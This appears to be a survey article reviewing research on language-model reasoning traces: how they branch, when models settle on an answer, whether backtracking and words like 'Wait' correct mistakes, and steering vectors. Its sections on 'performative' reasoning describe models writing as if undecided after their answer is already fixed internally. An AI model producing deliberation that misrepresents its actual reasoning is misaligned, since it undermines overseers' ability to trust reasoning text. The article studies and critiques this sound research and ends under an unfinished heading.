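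A network trained on the trees correctly classified answers as right or wrong 71 to 77% of the time, depending on the model, which was about 5.6 percentage points better on average than predictions from trace length alone. The size of a tree probably doesn't explain the gain, because Banfi and colleagues found that counts of steps and links in their graphs predicted correctness less well than length did. Jiang and colleagues linked errors to too much branching and too little, although they counted these patterns only in wrong responses. One miscalculation can also lead a well-shaped tree to a wrong answer.

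Zeng and colleagues measured how widely a model explores by its jump distance, the average number of links between one attempted solution and the next. In the make-24 trace, the path from 3 × 8 back to the start and on to the sum of 22 has two links. The path from there to the final solution has four, so the jump distance is 3. On make-24 puzzles, jump distance was one of the two best predictors of a right answer. Reasoning models also did better than the ordinary models they came from because they made more attempts and varied them more. Each attempt was about as likely to succeed as one by the ordinary models. This agrees with the finding that searching more broadly wins games of four-in-a-row.

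On a set of mathematics problems, the share of attempts that succeeded was by far the best predictor of whether a trace's answer was correct. This result is nearly circular, since a trace with a single attempt has a share of 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. *AbductionBench* (2026) is more informative. It used problems that ask for the best explanation of some observations, and found that wrong traces had more branching and backtracking around the middle.

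The benefit of wide exploration seems to depend on the task. When Zeng and colleagues generated three traces per make-24 puzzle and kept the one with the largest jump distance, QwQ-32B solved 82% of the puzzles, compared with 76% when they took a vote across the three. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* used nearly the opposite rule on competition mathematics. It kept whichever of 64 traces had the smallest share of failed steps, which raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over picking a trace at random. Most make-24 attempts fail and give little information about where the solution is, so a model has to try many different combinations. A mathematics problem often has only one or two workable routes, and a trace full of failed branches is more likely to have missed them.

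## When does a model settle on its answer?

A model can favour an answer long before it writes one down, so the text alone doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. Researchers have three ways of finding the favoured answer partway through a trace, and they often give different results.

### Three ways to date commitment

**Forced answering** cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately. The researcher adds the end-of-reasoning marker, followed by the opening of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Repeating this after every sentence gives a curve of each answer's probability over the course of the trace.

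**A probe** predicts the final answer from the model's activations, without changing the trace. Researchers train it on finished traces, where they know what the model answered, and then apply it to the opening parts of new ones.

**An LLM judge** reads the partial trace and picks the answer the model seems to be heading for, or none. It sees only the text that a human reader would see.

The invented figures below are for a four-option question on which the model's final answer is B. Whenever B's probability is below 0.5, another option is more probable.

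| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, probability of B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Forced answering, probability of B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| LLM judge | none | none | none | none | none | none | none | none | B |

The model commits to its answer at step 1 according to the probe, step 3 according to forced answering and step 8 according to the judge. The estimate also depends on the rule used to read a curve. On the forced-answering curve alone, B becomes the leading answer at step 3, rises most at step 5 and first passes 0.95 at step 7. Researchers have used all three kinds of rule.

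If a probe correctly predicts a model's final answer early in the reasoning trace, that doesn't by itself show that the model had settled on the answer by then, just as a forecaster can correctly predict an election result before anyone has voted.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the last change:

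$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Here $A_i$ is the answer after sentence $i$, and $A_0$ is the answer before any reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, the answer never changed on 98% of tasks where the model had to choose a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of questions with a numerical answer. Part of this difference is due to chance, since a first guess among four options will often match the final answer.

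On the multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer also changed and then changed back within three sentences about two to three times per trace. After smoothing out these brief changes, Datta and colleagues found that the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. They call much of this text redundant. But no one can tell which change is the last until the trace ends. A model that changed its answer once, at a random point, would on average write half its trace afterwards, even if it could have changed its answer again at any time.

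### Recall questions and harder ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It tested the models on MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA that usually takes several steps of reasoning.

A probe that used the activations of a single token was right only 32% of the time on R1's MMLU traces, averaged over all positions. A probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time. The researchers also trained this second kind of probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that the real probe reads the answer from the activations rather than computing it. The control is weak, because no probe could learn to answer new questions from random labels.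 The R1 probe's 68% accuracy on GPQA is stronger evidence, because the probe was trained only on MMLU.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the judge could name the answer only later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers measured the mismatch by how much faster or slower the probe's accuracy rose than the judge's, so that 0 means they rose at the same pace:

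| | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model keeps writing as if undecided even though its answer is already readable with high confidence. In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

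The judge was told that giving no answer was better than guessing too early, which must account for some of its delay. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they can't explain why R1's gap nearly disappears on GPQA. The contrast between the two sets is much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. Its probe did poorly on GPQA (51%), but forced answering shows a similarly modest contrast (0.334 and 0.185), so the probe is probably not the main reason.

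Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could read the answer only later in the trace for smaller models trained on R1's output. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

### Do reconsiderations go with doubt?

The word "Wait" is a poor sign of a change of mind if a model also writes it when its answer is never in doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation. They then selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of GPT-OSS-120B's 514.

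| Marked steps, per step of the trace | Consistently confident traces | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Such steps were therefore about half as frequent when the model was confident throughout. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. But R1 still wrote one every 50 steps in its consistently confident traces, compared with one every 22 in the others. The overall rates imply that about 15% of R1's marked steps, and 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's, fell in consistently confident traces. The other traces don't all contain a large shift either, since they include any trace that stays at 85% from start to finish. An easy question could also produce both high confidence and few reconsiderations, without either causing the other.

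Boppana and colleagues then tested whether reconsiderations tend to follow shifts in the model's answer. They defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked for reconsiderations within the next ten steps. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but on GPQA there was no difference. For GPT-OSS-120B, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, and the pattern reversed on GPQA. Other window lengths and thresholds changed the results substantially. The researchers conclude that there is no simple local link between shifts and reconsiderations. Their evidence connects reconsideration with doubt across a whole trace, but not with a change of belief at the point where the reconsideration appears.

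### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, argue that the answer usually arrives in one sentence. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA, forcing an answer after each sentence. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

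where $p_i$ is the probability of the final answer after sentence $i$. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After it, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its values with no reasoning and with the full trace, in any model or dataset.

Before the boundary, the model often had a different answer with some confidence. Traces with such an interim answer were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). The interim answers also recurred when gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem repeatedly, with a typical pair of traces sharing 71% of the interim answers found in either. Few other studies have tested for this recurrence.

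Gemma typically reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of the trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. This result and the seemingly contradictory one in *Reasoning Theater* could both be right. Scalena and colleagues had dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those are the cases where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text.

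The boundary may be sharp because a model forced to answer can copy the final number once a calculation has produced it. In the make-24 trace, forced answering would probably show a jump at passage 7, where the full expression appears. The boundary would then mark when the text contains enough to give the answer, and the model may have come to favour that answer earlier.

The researchers also edited gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems, changing some of the numbers by up to 5. The table gives the share of runs that kept the original answer.

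| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison makes the later text look less influential than the earlier text. When the researchers changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still use the intact derivation before it. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, which left the model no second copy. Even so, changing half the numbers in the later text altered the answer in more than a quarter of runs. If that text had no influence, the right-hand column would read 100%.

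Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the model has settled on its answer.

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the boundary as the model writes, so that the software can stop there. The abstract gives a reduction in trace length of up to 55%, the best result for any combination of model and dataset, whereas the conclusion gives 35%. With gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

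### What a forced answer can miss

Forced answering can date commitment too late, because the model may already be likely to reach an answer that it can't yet produce on demand. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut traces from Qwen3-32B after 10% of their length and compared forced answers with free continuations. On 70% of the mathematics problems, at least six of eight free continuations reached the right answer, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations gave −50, while the forced answer was 50.

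Wang and Zhu's experiment doesn't establish their subtitle's claim that models "know the answer before they can say it", because a model that continues freely from a partial trace can still solve the problem as it writes. Eight fresh attempts with no partial trace did nearly as well on these problems, so the high success rate mostly shows that the model can solve them. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in the partial traces with random ones, which lowered success by only 2.8 percentage points. They conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the result is equally consistent with the model hardly needing the partial trace. On GPQA, fresh attempts did 14 to 20 points worse than their method, so the partial traces did help there.

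Formatting can distort a forced answer too. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell when they added the last tenth of its trace. In 27% of traces, the model had written a command to draw a box around the answer, which biased the forced answer towards option A. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might think the model had changed its answer at the end of its reasoning.

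### Is it the content that moves the answer?

Ballon and colleagues fed partial traces back to five open-weight models in steps of 10% and forced an answer each time. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy rose by 18 to 33 percentage points between no trace and the full one. To find out whether length or style alone could produce this, they replaced the text with three controls of the same length:

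| Text supplied, at full length | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace, with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Extra length alone does almost nothing, and the usual style of a trace can do harm when the content belongs to another question. Most of the gain therefore comes from content about the question being asked, in its original order. Some shuffled traces may have helped because the answer, or words close to it, was still intact after shuffling.

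The models' confidence in their final answer rose gradually along the trace, whereas Scalena and colleagues report a sudden jump. Both findings can be true, because averaging over traces can make sudden jumps look gradual. If half of the traces jump from 0.1 to 0.9 a third of the way through and the other half jump two-thirds of the way through, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, although no single trace is ever at 0.5.

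On 7 to 11% of GPQA questions, the model was right with no trace and wrong with the full one. Ballon and colleagues also took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger model. Given the first 80% of a GPQA trace, the second model was right 16 to 25% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 26 to 50% if it could continue reasoning first. So a model can still reach the right answer from a trace that points to a wrong one, though less often as the trace gets longer.

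### Settling on a view of an opponent

Some tasks require the model to settle several questions. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but two players who both defect score lower than two who both cooperate. The model faced five fixed opponents and saw the ten most recent rounds. After every sentence of its trace, the researchers forced it to identify the opponent's strategy and choose a move.

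| Opponent | Where the view of the opponent settles (median share of the trace) |
|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 40% |
| Plays at random | 67% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat: starts by cooperating, then copies the model's last move | 88% |

The model settled on a move a median of 98% of the way through the trace, usually well after it had formed its view of the opponent. This order suggests that the view shapes the move, although the researchers did not alter the view to test this.

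Tirapongprasert and colleagues report that the model sometimes commits too soon to a wrong view and then rarely reconsiders. In one round against tit-for-tat, it considered the right strategy at first, but within the first 6% of the trace it switched to the idea that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it, and eventually defected. On average, reasoning lowered the probability of cooperating, the best move against tit-for-tat, from 0.71 before the trace to 0.35 after it.

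Committing too early doesn't explain all of these errors. Of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong view, 94.6% had shown the right one earlier in the trace. In one of them, the model held the right view for about 17 sentences, then abandoned it late in the trace after rereading an old round. The 94.6% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the readings can swing widely and a single brief swing may be enough to count. Some of the wrong views may not be reasoning errors, since after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects.

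### Idle text or checking?

Text that leaves the answer unchanged may still be worth writing. Suppose a model favours the right answer in 95 of 100 traces, then checks its work every time and corrects three of the five errors. The check raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, but it looks idle in the 97 traces where it changes nothing. Judging whether later text is idle therefore requires looking at many traces, including those in which the favoured answer was wrong.

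*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses nine models and seven sets of problems to argue that some reasoning steps contribute little to the answer. It compares when the correct answer becomes readable in the activations with when it first appears in the text, and the two agree on only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the reading from the activations has stopped changing but the model is still writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

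A second result in the same paper is less convincing. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. But a random cut will often fall before the model has an answer, so the gap would appear even if the later text were useful for checking. The internal reading also measures only the probability of the correct answer, so we can learn little from these steps about checks on a wrong answer.

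Early stopping gives a more direct estimate. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and halved the tokens. Most of the omitted text evidently didn't affect the answer, but some did. On the logic puzzles, stopping gpt-oss-20b early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered its accuracy from 97% to 86%. Such losses overstate what the later text contributes, because they come partly from probes that stop a trace before the model has settled.

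Later text can also make the answer worse. Wang and Zhu's method stops the trace early and takes a vote among the continuations, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics from 75.6% to 81.4%. Voting may explain some of the gain, but on the 29 problems that the method corrected, the full trace had first reached the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They warn against calling it useless, because they measured only its effect on a forced answer. It might still adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question. The later text can also change the answer even after the probe shows high confidence. In one case, R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe reached 90% for an answer that would have been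 right in Python 2. At step 38 R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's reading changed to another answer, so stopping at 90% would have kept the mistake.

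## Does turning back correct mistakes?

R1's late switch from a Python 2 answer to a Python 3 one corrected a mistake, but most of what researchers call backtracking doesn't change the answer or the method. They use the term for the word "Wait", for a recheck that confirms the earlier result, and for a change of answer or method. Whether backtracking looks useful depends largely on which of these they count.

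### How often do models turn back?

The word itself is the easiest to count, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) sampled 100 traces for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and had Qwen3-8B, which wrote the traces, score each line for backtracking. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in over a million traces, most of them from a small Qwen2.5 model. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located every answer proposed in a trace and checked whether it differed from the one before.

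| What counts | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | 3.9 times per 1,000 tokens (Qwen3-8B) | Kou and colleagues |
| A line with a score of 20 or more | in about 97% of AIME 2024 traces | Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
| A line with a score of 60 or more | in about 83% of the same traces | Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
| A change of strategy | in 6.3% of traces | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro |
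| A wrong answer replaced by a right one | mostly under 2% of rechecks | Kang and colleagues |

The models and problems differ, so only the second and third rows are directly comparable. The low figure for changes of strategy fits the finding in *ReasonOps* that most backtracking passages recheck a single calculation or fact.

Instructions to LLM judges vary just as much. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists "Wait", "But" and "However" as signs of backtracking in mathematics, but requires a clear change of direction on law-school admission questions. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tells its judge to ignore contrast words unless the model actually corrects something. Kou and colleagues report that an LLM judge's labels can even show the opposite trend in revisions from human labels.

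### After the first answer

Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of rechecks left the answer unchanged. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Most first answers are right, so the share of wrong ones that the model corrects is more informative. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. So 19.1% of first answers were wrong, and further reasoning would have corrected a net one in five of them. This is probably an overestimate, because the program that detects answers sometimes stops a trace too early. Still, on MATH-500, stopping at the first answer more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

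The definition also excludes turning back before the first answer. In the make-24 trace, 3 × 8 was never a complete solution, so Kang and colleagues would find no reflection there.

Models proposed more answers per trace on easy problem sets than on hard ones, which suggests that rechecking is partly a habit. But a model can't recheck an answer until it has one, and on hard problems the first answer comes late.

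### Tests where the right response is known

Kou and colleagues give a model the correct opening steps of a solution, and separately the same steps with one arithmetic error added. They record whether "wait", "hmm", "actually" or a similar word appears within two sentences. If $H$ is the share of cases with such a word after an error, and $F$ the share after correct steps, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

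where $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the words separate errors from correct steps better, and a lower $c$ means that the model uses them more readily in either case. Suppose one model writes them after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps, and another after 80% and 40%. Both have a $d'$ of about 1.1, so the second catches more errors only because it raises the alarm more often. In OLMo-3, an open model, one form of reinforcement learning improved the separation and also made the model readier to use the words. Its "Wait" does respond to mistakes, but a reader can't treat each one as a sign of a mistake.

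Mazes allow a test without any such words. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, placed models in about 2,500 dead ends, where only reversing the last move can lead to the goal. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average probability of reversing | 0.007 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-8B, dead ends where the probability was zero | 2,422 | 1,824 |
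| SmolLM3-3B, average probability of reversing | 0.065 | 0.169 |
| SmolLM3-3B, dead ends where the probability was zero | 476 | 357 |

Qwen3-8B's average combines two different results. After training, the model still never reversed in nearly three-quarters of the dead ends, but in the rest its average probability of reversing was about 0.57. Its low starting probability may come from the earlier training, which used 30,000 computer-generated solutions. If those solutions contained no wrong turns, they gave the model no examples of reversing.

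The researchers also inserted a step from an unrelated problem into partial mathematics solutions. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 5.5 percentage points more often, and Gemma 3 12B 4.2 points more often. This is weaker evidence of backtracking than the maze results, because a model that ignored the step would do as well as one that noticed and rejected it.

A model can also turn back at the right time but to the wrong step. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) therefore gives the top grade only for returning to the last correct step, and a lower grade for going back too far.

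### Permission to undo a move

In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight models drew a path through each of 500 grid puzzles, one move at a time. The path had to obey rules such as separating stones of different colours. In one version, the models could undo moves.

Every model then reached the end of the path more often. The distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 model, for example, went from 50% to 88%. But solving the puzzle also requires obeying the rules. The solve rate rose by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points for some of the weaker models, which is at most 14 puzzles out of 500 and could be chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best model, it fell from 16.0% to about 10.2%, which is less likely to be chance.

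A likely reason for the mismatch is that the program shows a model when it has no legal moves left, but the model must work out for itself whether its path breaks a rule. Permission to undo moves therefore helps with dead ends that the program shows.

The reason GPT-OSS-120B got worse is less clear. It typically took about 1.2 steps for each step of its final path, so it undid about one move for every ten it kept. Magistral Small, one of the models that gained, undid about six for every ten. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that training rewards confident answers and so discourages strong models from revising, but they did not test this. GPT-OSS-120B had already lost 5.6 points when it had to move step by step instead of writing out the whole path, so it may just perform worse when the format changes.

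### Backtracking without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing a trace. It passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, and researchers can read its highest-scoring answer after every pass. They gave it 260 four-option questions, ran 30 passes on each, and repeated this with the options in 25 different orders.

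The paper counts a case as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three passes in a row and a different one later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". In 72% of the changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper compares this with a chance rate of 25%, but every abandoned answer in its table is one of three wrong options, so chance is 33%. The observed rate is still well above that. Stock phrases cannot have produced the pattern, because backtracking was identified from changes in the leading answer and not from the model's wording.

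The new answer was right only 52% of the time. Even so, accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in the rest, and Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate "specifically because it revises". The comparison doesn't show this, because the two groups contain different questions. When Huginn changes its answer from "fish" to "echinoderm", it has some information relevant to the question. The questions on which it never changes its answer include some for which it has none, and it would do worse on those even if revising had no effect. A fairer test would compare its answers at an early pass with its final answers on all the questions, including any where it switched away from a right answer.

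### Does backtracking make traces fail?

The opposite inference, from failure to harmful backtracking, has the same weakness. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that traces with a change of strategy were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. Their separate results for each type of problem look very different:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Traces with a change | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
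|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

About 83% of the traces with a change come from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed strategy. The overall gap therefore mostly reflects which problems prompt a change. Math problems also vary in difficulty, and when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. The remaining 8 points don't show that changing strategy did harm, because attempts already going badly are more likely to include a change. The positive difference for crosswords was no longer statistically significant in this comparison.

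Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that correct traces often contained an early, isolated backtrack, while in incorrect traces backtracks came in clusters and continued to the end. In the last twentieth of the AIME 2024 traces, 21 to 25% of the lines in incorrect traces scored as backtracking at the moderate thresholds, compared with 4 to 5% in correct ones. But a model usually stops once it has a solution that passes its checks, so correct traces will tend to end with little backtracking whether or not late backtracking does harm.

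Some clusters may also stem from a single word. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting one "wait" made further ones up to 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Several "Wait" sentences in a row are therefore weak evidence of several separate doubts.

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) warns against too much reflection because accuracy falls as reflection words increase. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) calls self-correction overstated because a wrong first step is usually followed by a wrong answer. Problem difficulty could explain both patterns, since harder problems may prompt more reflection and also make wrong first steps and wrong answers more likely.

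### Banning the word "Wait"

Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped models from writing 17 words, including "wait", "but" and "check". Across three models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of competition problems, this shortened the traces by 13 to 31% and changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +6.0 percentage points. The AIME figures come from five runs on 30 problems, so a two-point change is only three answers.

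Smaller Qwen3 models, trained on the output of stronger ones, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained this way depend on the words, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning do not. But the Qwen3 model that held up was also the largest, so its size may explain the difference.

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list of reflection words in two small models trained on R1's output. The ban raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on three of four benchmarks and lowered it by 1.7 on the fourth. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 5 points on AIME. Banning other words of similar frequency gave worse results in every comparison, so removing reflection words seems to do less harm than removing ordinary ones. However, traces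 were capped at 4,096 tokens, while the larger models in the previous study averaged over 12,000 on the same AIME problems. If the ban shortened traces, it may have helped simply by letting more of them finish within the cap.

One experiment suggests otherwise. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), blocking "thinking tokens" clearly lowered accuracy in mathematics, while blocking other tokens hardly lowered it. The experiment selected thinking tokens by how much the model's activations at those tokens reveal about the correct answer, so its list may include words that affect accuracy more than "Wait" does.

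Banning the usual backtracking words mainly shows that models can often do without them. It can't show whether backtracking itself is useful, because models continue to check their work in different words. With the ban in place, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root of an equation and tested its solution in both original equations.

### When does reconsidering help?

Whether reconsidering pays depends on how often the current answer is right. If $p$ is that probability, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

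$$\text{gain} = (1-p)\,c - p\,s$$

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro provide the numbers for one case. After Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered the MATH-500 problems, they ran it again with an added sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, which means that $c$ and $s$ were both about 23%. It gained only because most of its first answers were wrong. With the same rates, a model that was right 85% of the time would lose about 16 points. Stronger models probably spoil far fewer answers, since nearly all their rechecks confirm what they had. (The second run also gave the model more text to work in, so crediting the gain to the request to reconsider would require a comparison with a neutral sentence.)

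This explains much of the apparent conflict. In a dead end, the current path is always wrong, so turning back can only help. After Qwen3-8B's first answer, $p$ is about 0.8, and most rechecks have nothing to correct. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) likewise found that further reasoning helps most when the model gives its current answer a low probability, and adds little when that probability is high. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the answer's probability jumps, which usually extends or rethinks the work, from one that comes after the jump, which usually rechecks it. Pooling the two kinds would hide any benefit of the first.

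Turning back can also fail because the abandoned work stays in the text. The deletions in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* showed that a model may be right to leave a branch and still do worse because it wrote that branch.

To settle this, researchers would need to measure $c$ and $s$ separately at the same points in many traces, by resampling with and without the reconsideration, however it is worded. Du and colleagues did something close to this for single steps. Removing the internal signal for backtracking may prevent reconsideration better than banning words. Asking models how sure they are would be a poor way to choose the points. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence in an answer correlated only weakly (0.22 within a trace) with whether it then committed to that answer.

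## What inside the model makes it turn back or stop?

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it will stop, but its activations may be a better one. Researchers compare the activations when the model turns back with those at other moments. They then change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Finding a direction and steering along it

Researchers treat the activations at a token, usually several thousand numbers, as the coordinates of a point. The usual method takes two sets of moments, such as confident and doubtful answer proposals, and subtracts the average point of one set from that of the other:

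$$v = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

Here $M^+$ is the set of confident proposals, $M^-$ is the set of doubtful ones, and $h(p)$ is the activations at proposal $p$ in one layer of the model. The difference-in-means direction $v$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

Suppose each token had only two numbers. Two confident proposals lie at (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average to (5, 4), and two doubtful ones lie at (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (2, 3). The direction is the difference between the averages, (5, 4) − (2, 3) = (3, 1). Multiplying a point's coordinates by the matching coordinates of the direction and adding the results measures how far the point lies along it. The confident proposals get 15 (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) and 23, and the doubtful ones get 5 and 13, so any cutoff between 13 and 15 separates them.

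Steering tests whether the direction has any effect. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a doubtful proposal at (2, 3) moves to (5, 4), the average of the confident proposals. If the model then turns back less often, moving along $v$ affects backtracking. A reading alone couldn't establish this, because confident proposals also differ from doubtful ones in other ways. For example, they tend to come later in the trace, so $v$ may partly encode position.

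Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to three models trained on R1's output, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. GPT-4o labelled the traces from 500 tasks. To get a direction for each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the passages with that label and the token just before each passage, then subtracted the average over all the traces. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The directions for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples had the same effect on those behaviours.

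These averages include the words of the backtracking passages, so the direction could partly represent the word "Wait". The researchers avoided early layers, where the directions closely matched particular tokens. But they chose among the remaining layers by how much the direction changed the model's next-token predictions, which may favour directions that affect wording.

### Signals that come before "Wait"

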